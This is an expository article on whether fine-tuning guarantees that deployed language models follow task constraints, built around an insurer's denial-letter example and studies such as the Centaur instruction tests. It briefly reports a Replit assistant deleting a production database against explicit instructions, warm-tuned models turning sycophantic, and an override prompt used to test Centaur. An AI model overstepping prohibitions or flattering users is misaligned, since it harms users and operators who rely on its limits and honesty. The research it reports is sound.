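# What Fine-Tuning Does and Does Not Guarantee About Task Fidelity in Deployed Language Models

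## What does it mean for a language model to be faithful to a task?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to write. A company can use it to get the model to write in its house style, fill in forms the usual way, or answer requests where the untuned model would merely have continued the text. Task fidelity is a separate property, which an output has when it obeys the rule, document or instruction that governs the case. Fine-tuning can raise task fidelity, lower it or leave it unchanged, and a well-written output gives little sign of which has happened. Many deployers nevertheless treat fine-tuning as an assurance that every output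 will be faithful.

### Training and prompting

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines a token as a word or part of a word. A model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. To produce an answer, the software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, and nothing in this loop compares the finished answer with a rule.

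During pre-training, the long first phase, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that produce the probabilities) until its predictions fit the training text well. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on prompts paired with the desired answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. The dataset can be small. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Fine-tuning on a broad mix of instructions and responses is called instruction tuning, and it produces a model that acts on requests. Fine-tuning on material from one field or job, such as law or claims handling, is called domain fine-tuning.

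Preference training rewards outputs that people prefer or that a scoring model rates highly. In the older method, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes the language model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the qualities developers try to improve this way.

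Either sort of training can change all of a model's weights, or it can leave them fixed and train a small added set, called an adapter. The common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It needs relatively little memory, and Türkoğlu cites a variant that needs even less, tuning a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning can take very little computation compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation). The supervised tuning that began turning it into InstructGPT, a model for following instructions, took 4.9, and the preference training took 60. This tuning still greatly changed how the model answered. Türkoğlu recounts that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3.

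The prompt is the text that a model receives at the moment of use. It changes no weights. It contains the particulars of a case, such as the customer's claim, the policy, and the instruction to keep the reply under 200 words. Often a retrieval step finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Türkoğlu describes a small test in which such a system had to name world leaders. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders right and 4% of the 2018 ones. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the model that wrote them. Roughly, the weights hold what cases have in common, and the prompt has to supply the details of each one.

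### The insurer's letter

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on its past letters to customers whose claims it denied. Each letter has to state how long the customer has to appeal. Nearly all the past letters give 30 days, because nearly all the insurer's products do. One product has a 14-day window, set by a policy document that the insurer attaches to the prompt. The model drafts a letter to a customer who holds this product. The letter is kind, correctly laid out and clear about the reason for the denial, but it gives the deadline as 30 days. A customer who trusts it may appeal on day 20, after the window has closed.

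A *tendency* is what a model is likely to do on average over a kind of input. In denial letters, this model tends to write in the house style and put 30 in the deadline sentence, because training raised the probability of 30 there far more often than that of 14. A *governing constraint* is a rule, document or instruction that determines what counts as a correct output in a particular case. Here, it is the attached policy, which requires 14. *Task fidelity* is the degree to which outputs satisfy the governing constraints of the task actually set. One can measure it over a batch of letters as the share that satisfy all their constraints.

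The insurer trained the tendency into the model, but whether it agrees with the constraint depends on the customer. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (models that use tools to program), makes much the same distinction. It tags each of its 642 constraints by whether the instruction matches what the model does by default, conflicts with it, or does neither. The deadline rule matches the default for most of the insurer's customers but conflicts with it for the 14-day customers.

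The example is not far from practice. Allstate, a large American insurer, uses generative AI to take jargon out of the 50,000 messages it sends customers each day and to make them more empathetic, according to Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025). That is work on style. The content of a denial letter has rules of its own. For employee benefit plans in the United States, the federal regulation in eCFR's *Claims procedure* requires the letter to describe the plan's review procedures and their time limits, and it requires safeguards to verify that decisions accord with "governing plan documents". (The same regulation gives claimants at least 60 days to appeal, or 180 in a group health plan, so the insurer's 30 and 14 must belong to some other line of business.)

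Leaving one line out of such a letter can have legal consequences. In 2011 the insurer MetLife sent Dionisio Santana-Díaz a final denial of disability benefits. MetLife told him in the letter that he could sue but left out the plan's three-year limit for doing so. He sued about a year and a half too late by MetLife's count. In *Santana-Díaz v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company*, Circuit Judge Thompson (2016) held that the omission made the limit inapplicable, even though it was in the plan, and revived the suit.

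### What fidelity is not

Being faithful to a task is different from being accurate. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source provided, from factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world. A text can have either without the other. In medical transcription, an example from *SCOPE* (2025), the text has to match the medical record, so adding a true statement that isn't in the record is an error. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, give the converse example of a tool that extracts clinical notes, which should keep the symptoms a patient reports even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Correcting those symptoms without saying so would make the note more medically accurate but less faithful to what the patient reported.

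Task fidelity is somewhat broader than faithfulness to a source, because the constraint a model must follow can be a simple prohibition, with no source text to misreport. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

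Fluency is simpler to separate. A letter with the sentence "You has 14 day for appeal" is bad English and has the deadline right.

Helpfulness is harder to separate from fidelity, because following instructions is part of what people mean by the word, and training for it does improve fidelity somewhat. In the InstructGPT tests that Türkoğlu recounts, people preferred the tuned model's answers, but it still added information absent from the supplied text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Helpfulness and fidelity can also conflict. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that five models fine-tuned to sound warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user. In the insurer's case, an upset customer with the short window might write on day 20 to ask whether there is still time to appeal, and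 a model inclined to please could wrongly say yes.

Domain fine-tuning most readily teaches a model to sound like an expert. The insurer's model may well have learned to write "adverse benefit determination", to refer to plan provisions by number and to close with the proper notice of rights. A legal memo can likewise follow every convention of the trade and still apply the clause that most contracts contain, when the contract in question has a different one. The professional voice probably makes such a mistake harder to catch, because readers take it as a sign that the writer knows the material.

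### What "guarantee" can mean

Someone who believes that fine-tuning guarantees the right deadline may mean that most letters will be correct. Suppose that of every 100 denial letters, 98 go to customers with a 30-day deadline and 2 to customers with a 14-day deadline. A model that ignores the policy and always writes 30 is right 98% of the time, but it gives every customer with a 14-day deadline the wrong date.

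A statistical bound is a stronger claim, that the failure rate is below some figure, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000, and an aviation safety target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The conditions matter as much as the figure. A model can meet a bound on errors across all denial letters and still get every 14-day letter wrong, and a bound based on last year's products may not hold once the insurer launches a new one.

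Enforcement differs in that some mechanism makes the violation impossible. If ordinary software copies the deadline from a product table into a fixed sentence, the model cannot get it wrong, though the table itself might be wrong. Constrained decoding also enforces a formal rule, by blocking any token that would break it. Fine-tuning does not make violations impossible, because it changes how probable tokens are and the model can still output 30.

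Companies that offer fine-tuning mostly make promises about a model's average behavior. OpenAI's guide says fine-tuning produces a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content". OpenAI's *Model optimization* says fine-tuning can make formatting consistent, but it also warns that output is non-deterministic and that developers must keep measuring it.

Deployers, though, usually have something closer to enforcement in mind. No survey settles this, but their behaviour suggests it. An insurer that tunes a model on its letters and then sends the drafts out unread is relying on every draft, because each customer gets only one letter. But its evidence, typically a good score on a set of test letters, supports only a claim about average performance.

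*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) shows how much a model's average accuracy can differ from its reliability. On instructions about word count, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship that year, had an accuracy of 96.0%. This fell to 88.0% when a pass also required the model to satisfy reworded versions of the same task. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

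Consistent results don't show that a model is faithful to its task either. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent therefore scores 1 whether it always succeeds or always fails. A model that writes 30 days in all ten drafts for a customer to whom 14 days applies gets the top consistency score, even though every draft is wrong.

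Teams that deploy these systems seem to know most of this. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 deployed agents closely. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further tuning. Five used supervised fine-tuning, and four of those combined the tuned model with an untuned one. The sample leans toward the researchers' own contacts and projects that reached deployment, so deployers in general may be less careful.

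Deployers may also fine-tune models less often, at least closed ones. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. The problem remains for deployers who use an off-the-shelf assistant, because they rely on someone else's instruction tuning and preference training to make it follow their prompts.

### Constraints that a program can check, and the rest

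A bound and most kinds of enforcement both require a way to tell when an output breaks the constraint. *LIFT* (2026), a collection of writing tasks for testing and training models, divides constraints into verifiable and judged ones. Ordinary code can check whether a verifiable constraint is met, such as writing in uppercase, using the word "cards" three to six times, or making the section headers match the outline. Length limits and lists of permitted values are also verifiable. For judged constraints, a language model scores the text against written criteria. "Keep the author's claim" and "apply this clause" need this kind of judgement, from a model or a person.

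The insurer's deadline falls between the two. *The Stability Trap* (2026) has a category that fits it: instructions that, unlike those about tone, have a definite right answer but take reading comprehension to check. Whether code can check the deadline depends on how the insurer keeps its records. If a database field holds 14 for this product, a few lines of code can compare it with the letter. If the 14 appears only in clause 9 of a prose policy, with an exception two pages later, somebody has to read the policy. Many real tasks are like the second case. Among the 31 practitioners who described their evaluation methods to Pan and colleagues, 74% used human review, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rule-based checks. The interviews suggest that this is because customer support, HR and compliance work calls for expertise that syntactic checks miss.

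Conditional rules make faithfulness harder to check. *The Stability Trap* excludes them from its tests because, under a rule like "if eligible, do X", the absence of X is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the rule, or the customer may not have been eligible. A checker who does not know which product the customer holds will see nothing wrong with a letter that says 30 days.

A model can violate some constraints without changing its output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "read each file individually", where the finished text can be identical whether or not the model did it. If the insurer instructed its model to take every deadline from the attached policy, the letter to a customer with 30 days would be the same even if the model ignored the attachment. Ignoring it could change only the 14-day letters, and a random sample of 50 letters would contain one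 of those on average.

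## What does fine-tuning change in a model?

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, the loss. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the formula is

loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the model's probability for each token, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Training averages the loss over all the examples and changes the weights to bring that average down.

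The formula has no term that represents a rule. If the insurer's past letters all follow the policies attached to them, a model that follows the policies will fit the letters better, so the loss indirectly favors following them. The strength of this effect depends on how often the policies change the answer.

### What ignoring the policy costs

Suppose the insurer trains on letters with each customer's policy in the prompt, and 98% of the letters say 30 days while 2% say 14. Compare two models that write everything else equally well. One reads the policy perfectly and gives the right number a probability of 1, so its loss on the deadline is zero. The other ignores the policy. The best it can do is match the frequencies, with 0.98 for "30" and 0.02 for "14", and its average loss on the deadline is

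−0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098 nats

Ignoring the policy adds an average of about 0.1 nats to the loss on each letter (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). If a letter has 400 tokens, that is about 0.00025 nats per token, which a developer watching the average loss would hardly notice. If the insurer's staff wrote "unfortunately" in half their letters and "regrettably" in the other half, with no pattern a model could predict, that one word would add ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on each letter, about seven times as much as ignoring the policy.

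The individual training steps also cancel out once the model gives "30" a probability of 0.98 where the letter states the deadline. Each 30-day letter pushes the score for "30" up in proportion to the missing probability, 0.02, and each 14-day letter pushes it down in proportion to 0.98. Over 100 letters, the 98 upward pushes total 1.96, and so do the 2 downward pushes. After that, only a change that makes the number depend on the policy can lower the loss, by at most 0.098 nats per letter. A model that already copies numbers reliably from its prompt may not need such a change, but the loss does little to stop training from weakening that habit.

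How strongly training pushes the model to read the policy depends heavily on the mix of examples. If half the letters gave 14 days, ignoring the policy would add 0.69 nats of loss per letter, and the push would be much stronger. If the insurer launched the 14-day product only after training, every example would give 30 days, both models would have zero loss, and nothing in the training data would distinguish them.

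The same arithmetic explains which changes fine-tuning makes reliably. If all the example letters are in French, a model that predicts English text does badly on nearly every token, so training corrects the language quickly. Layout, register and the usual contents of a letter also recur across the examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports this pattern in Llama-3 base models fine-tuned on math problems and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more.

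### Following instructions after very little training

The ability to follow requests also takes surprisingly little training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models in ways that would not be expected to teach this ability. They scored each resulting model by how often a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. Llama-2-7B scored 2.4% before any fine-tuning.

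In one experiment, a model was trained on about 1,000 responses with the instructions deleted, so it could learn what a good response looks like but not which response goes with which request. It still scored 43.3%, probably because the base model could already match responses to requests. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. But it assigned an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a further list of questions.

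The experiments also included training on a single narrow task. A Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from titles scored 22.9%, and one trained only on grade-school math scored 23.7%. When someone asked these models for a recipe or a biography, they mostly produced one in ordinary prose. The exception was a model trained on chess game records, which answered nearly everything with a chess game. In a small case of spillover, the math model tended to end unrelated answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did.

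Finally, Hewitt and colleagues did no training and instead wrote three rules that adjust the base model's token probabilities as it generates text, by multiplying them with a second set of probabilities and rescaling the result. Hewitt's blog post, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, gives the details. One rule steadily raises the score for ending the answer, by up to 15 points over the first 250 tokens. Another changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens, such as lowering those of "I" and "should", which the base model overused in needless hedging. The third subtracts 1.5 points from the score of any token already used. With these rules, Llama-2-7B scored 24.4%, about as well as after the math training.

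None of the three rules refers to the instruction. Any connection between the answers and the request came from the base model, and the rules only made answer-like text more probable. So a model can start behaving like an assistant without gaining any new way to follow the details of a request. The scores don't measure how well the answers followed those details, because the judge compared whole answers rather than checking each constraint.

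The insurer's model will write denial letters in the company's style, but if a customer sends it something unlike a claim, it will probably respond much as a general assistant would. Hewitt and colleagues advise deployers to test a narrowly tuned model as thoroughly as they would a general-purpose chatbot.

### What adapters and full tuning learn

Some kinds of fine-tuning change a model's wording more than others. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared adapters with full tuning, which changes all the weights. For each token in the answers of tuned models, mainly from the Llama-2 family, it measured how far the tuned model's probabilities had moved from the base model's.

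Models fine-tuned with adapters mostly made the same predictions as the original model. In one comparison at 7 billion parameters, the average gap between their predictions (measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical) was 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. The tokens that changed were largely openers such as "However" and style words such as "typically". After full fine-tuning, the gaps were 1.08 and 0.59, so the changes were larger and ran through the whole sentence. Using 52 or even 326 times as many examples did not make the adapter models' answers significantly better.

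Full tuning also led to more false statements, many of which seem to have come from the training data. Four experts marked the false or irrelevant phrases in the answers, and about 72% of those phrases appeared in the training examples. The overlap alone is weak evidence, since common phrases would appear in any large dataset, but the experts also read the examples containing the marked phrases and found that the models tended to reuse phrases from examples on similar subjects. When asked what causes the northern lights, a fully tuned Llama-2-7B explained where and when people can see them. That information was correct but came from a training example about something else. The insurer's "30" could get into a 14-day letter in a similar way.

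Learning a style can make a model's answers less accurate. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on long, thorough answers from question-and-answer forums, it wrote long answers even on subjects it had little information about, and filled them with fabrications. They then had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and trained a second model on the shortened versions. Experts compared the two models' answers, and in about half of the comparisons, only the model trained on long answers had made something up.

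The contrast between adapters and full tuning now looks less general than it did in 2024. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters learn as well as full tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, but fall behind when the data exceed what the added weights can hold. It also found that adapters need a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times higher than full tuning does. Ghosh and colleagues used the same rate for both, so their adapters may have learned little partly because the steps were too small. But Thinking Machines measured the loss, not the truth of the answers, so its results don't show that a well-trained adapter avoids borrowing. An adapter that fits the examples as closely as full tuning might borrow from them as much.

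LoRA and full fine-tuning still change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adapters introduce new, dominant directions into the weight matrices that full tuning doesn't, and that scaling these directions down recovers much of what the model had forgotten. Overall, models tuned with adapters forget less than fully tuned ones. That is a reason to prefer adapters where the base model already reads documents well, but it doesn't show whether they improve that ability.

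### Where in the model the changes fall

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the output of the last layer determines the token probabilities. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning changed the top layers most, as one might expect if it changed only the choice of words. In the largest model, the internal representations before and after tuning stayed almost the same through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. In the final layer, the similarity fell to about 0.94.

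But training only those layers worked badly. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's layers into five equal blocks and placed adapters in only some of them. On grade-school math, a 1-billion-parameter model got 13.5% right with adapters in the top block alone, compared with 19% with adapters throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model got 37.5% right with adapters only in an upper-middle block, compared with 28% with adapters throughout. So the largest changes are not necessarily the most useful, and getting better at a task seems to require changes in lower layers, before the model selects words.

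It is uncertain how far this generalizes. The advantage of the middle blocks was only three points in the 32-billion-parameter model. When the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned 13-billion-parameter models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. A map of where the weights changed also doesn't show what the model now does with an attached policy. That depends partly on its attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another and which tuning can also reweight.

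### Examples that stay unlearned

A fine-tuned model may not learn all of its own training examples, even after training has converged. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from several families to convergence, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the example's answer among plausible wrong ones. They asked the model each question several times and counted the example as unlearned if the model chose the right answer in fewer than 20% of the runs. Across ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned on average. The true share might differ somewhat, because a model may be able to write an answer that it fails to pick from a list.

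The failures were not random. Xue and colleagues identify five causes:

- The base model lacked knowledge that the example presupposes.
- The base model already favored a different answer with high confidence.
- Training examples contradicted each other.
- Later examples overwrote earlier ones.
- The pattern was too rare or complex for the amount of training.

The model may get a 14-day letter wrong for several of these reasons. Such letters are rare, and a base model that has read many 30-day deadlines may lean toward 30 before fine-tuning. If the insurer trained on its letters without attaching the policies, the examples would also contradict each other, because nearly identical prompts would call for different deadlines and the model would have no way to tell which one applied.

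Developers can reduce the problem. Further pre-training on relevant material raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while longer fine-tuning helped only marginally in these fields. For patterns that had received too little training, continuing for as long as validation results improved raised Qwen-7B's score from 88.2% to 90.1%. No single remedy fixed every kind of failure, and average scores could rise while a group of examples stayed unlearned.

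### Fitting the examples less closely

An example answer is usually one of many good ones, but the standard loss treats each of its tokens as the only right choice and pushes that token's probability toward 1. In *SoFT*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this when the examples cover several kinds of task. After standard fine-tuning on a mix of math, code, science and general reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 82.7% to 87.1% on science questions but fell from 52.0% to 42.3% on competition-style math, although math made up a quarter of the training data. After Qwen3-8B was trained on tool-use tasks, its score rose from 7.3% to 16.0% on terminal tasks but fell from 40.2% to 21.1% on a test of calling software functions.

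Their alternative sets a minimum probability for each example token and otherwise keeps the target as close as possible to the base model's probabilities. If the minimum is 0.7 and the base model gives the example token 0.1, the target for that token becomes 0.7, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.3 in the same proportions as before. If the base model already gives the token more than 0.7, the target is the same as the base model's probabilities. Models trained this way moved only about a tenth as far from the base model as with standard fine-tuning. They also had the best overall score in all three of the study's settings and beat the base model on 22 of 24 tests.

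Jing and colleagues found that closer imitation of the examples did not mean better performance. They measured how much of the shortfall in probability on example tokens each method closed. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, their own method closed the least, 7.2%, and had the best overall score. The method that closed the most, 41.2%, scored lower than the starting model had before fine-tuning.

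Soft targets are therefore a better way to learn from examples, at least on these tests, but they contain no rule either. Leaving some probability on alternatives makes sense for wording, where "regrettably" is as good as "unfortunately", but a deadline has only one right number. If the base model gave "14" a probability of 0.1 in a 14-day letter, the target in the example above would leave 0.3 on other tokens, probably much of it on "30", because the method cannot distinguish a choice of words from a term of the policy.

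### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Many researchers have argued that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The hypothesis comes from a 2023 paper that introduced LIMA, a set of about 1,000 example conversations. The 2024 results from Hewitt and Ghosh fit it well. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes from the literature that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but its own experiments suggest that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

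Raghavendra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the hypothesis. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA conversations and another on 1,000 math problems with worked solutions. The copy tuned on conversations got 14.7% of a set of test problems right, and the copy tuned on math got 46.5%. If tuning taught only how to present an answer, the kind of example should not have mattered so much. Some of the gap, though, may come from the math copy having learned the format of the test. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy also kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law, long after the format was right.

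The same experiment shows how easily style can be mistaken for ability. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the math problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the math copy was right three times as often. A deployer who judged the two by how good their answers looked would have picked the less accurate one.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version. They define the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program may use a pre-trained model, which doesn't count toward its length, but any prompt, training data or adapter it adds does. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available.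 With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the base version of Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on grade-school math. None of the base models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided.

Under this definition, the last few points of accuracy may need a longer program, so Raghavendra's finding that more examples keep helping is not a refutation. Developers' own fine-tuning still matters a lot. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers could reach at most 58.4% on a math test starting from the base model, but 82.8% starting from the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version also needed a far shorter program to reach its best score. Its developers had included training data for that test, which may explain part of the gain.

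The claim that fine-tuning changes "only style" is too strong if it means that fine-tuning cannot make a model better at a task. It is closer to the truth for fine-tuning on a small, general set of examples. But a small change can affect more than style. The instruction "take the deadline from the attached policy" is 42 characters long, and it would matter more to a customer with a 14-day deadline than everything the model has learned about tone.

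## Does a model tuned on a domain still follow its instructions?

Fine-tuning can make a model very good at a task without making it depend on the task's instructions. Researchers have examined this closely in Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. When two researchers replaced its instructions with an unrelated order, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because it isn't clear that Centaur should have obeyed the order, but deployers can use the same kind of test on their own models.

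### How Centaur learned to predict people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, on transcripts from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices. Each transcript opens with the participant's instructions and then describes the session trial by trial. In a gardening task, for example, the participant has to learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. The record of each trial describes the tree, gives the participant's keypress in double angle brackets, and reports the points.

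The researchers trained an adapter that increased the number of weights by only 0.15%. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so training raised the probability Centaur gave to whatever each person did.

Centaur's score was the negative log-likelihood, which is the loss (−ln p for a choice to which the model gave probability p) averaged over all choices. Lower is better, and guessing between two keys scores ln 2, or 0.69. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44 and the untuned Llama 0.58. Cognitive models, small mathematical models that psychologists design for particular tasks, averaged 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, and the cognitive models about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

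Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data (lower scores are better). On a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61. On a task with three slot machines, where the closest training experiments had two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

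### An order to answer J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and scored it again on the same kind of human choices, with the prompts altered in one of three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the description of the trials.
- They deleted both, leaving only the participant's choices in their angle brackets.
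- They kept the trials but replaced the instructions with an order always to output J after an opening pair of angle brackets. The order added that this rule took precedence over all others.

Every choice follows such brackets, so an obedient model would have answered J every time.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. It also beat the untuned Llama on two of them, even though Llama had the correct instructions, according to the preprint of *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* When only the choices were left in the prompt, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks. But on every task, its predictions were significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones (p = 0.006 for one comparison and below 0.001 for the rest).

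Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's habit of repeating or alternating choices, and does not truly understand instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the test somewhat differently, with Centaur being told "Please choose option A" and continuing to choose the correct answers. Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

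The comparison with cognitive models is also less telling than it seems. Liu and Ding chose the tasks on which Centaur had the largest lead, and a lead can be large because the competition is poor. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, list the original scores next to the score for pure guessing:

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur, original prompt |
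|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Multitask reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Spatially correlated bandit (many slot machines) | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

On two tasks, Centaur with no instructions or the wrong ones did better than the untuned Llama with the right ones, so tuning helped more than correct instructions did on those tasks. The untuned Llama did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and on the gardening task the cognitive model did worse than guessing.

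Deleting the instructions doesn't remove all the information they convey, either. A gardening transcript still mentions how many points the participant would have earned by planting the tree, so a reader could work out the task after a few trials. This is why Liu and Ding added the instruction to answer J.

### Should Centaur have obeyed?

Centaur is meant to predict people's choices, and the people in these transcripts never received the order to answer J. If Centaur had followed the order in the gardening task by giving J a probability of 99%, and the participant had pressed each key half the time, its score would have been about 2.3, more than three times as bad as guessing. The transcript also makes the participant appear to disobey. When someone has pressed I several times despite an order to always answer J, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the order.

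This objection seems right about the scores. Ignoring the instruction gave the better prediction, so it can't show that Centaur failed to understand the instruction. But Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. That includes an experiment with the instruction "Always press J", which most people would presumably follow. Researchers also use Centaur in place of participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to generate 25 synthetic participants for each new experiment. This use requires Centaur to respond to changed instructions as people would.

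A fairer test would give the order to new participants and compare their choices with Centaur's, or have Centaur choose from the first trial onward without showing it a record of disobedience. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning, and found notable discrepancies between Centaur's responses and people's.

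Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found what looks like the opposite fault, in which Centaur followed instructions that a faithful simulation of a person would have failed to follow. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that the team got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and to respond in a reaction-time test in 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they attribute such behaviour to the model's lack of basic human limits, and add that successful prediction would not explain human thought anyway.

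That excuse doesn't apply to the insurer's model, because the insurer wants it to follow instructions. But its training is much like Centaur's, since it learns to predict what the insurer's staff wrote.

The test also doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged Centaur's ability to follow instructions. Centaur was tuned from a base Llama model, which may not have followed instructions well to begin with, and Liu and Ding did not report that model's scores on the altered prompts. The case does show that a model can become very good at predicting a domain without following its instructions.

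Centaur's creators don't appear to have answered the instruction tests directly. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response by publication. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It reports that Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model on a further set of new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. That supports the creators' claim that Centaur generalizes, but it doesn't address what happens when someone changes the instructions. The same study found that instruction-tuned models predict people's behavior slightly worse than base models do, so training a model to follow instructions may work against training it to imitate people.

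### Which parts of the prompt Centaur-like models use

Before Liu and Ding's paper, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) had separated the task information from the record of past choices. Centaur beat cognitive models even with no task in the prompt, but on other tasks it did worse than they did without the past choices in its prompt. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices.

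Oh and Gobet tested this idea more broadly, on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had tuned on the same data as Centaur. They measured how much of each model's improvement over guessing survived as they removed parts of the prompt:

retention = (guessing score − score with altered prompt) / (guessing score − score with full prompt)

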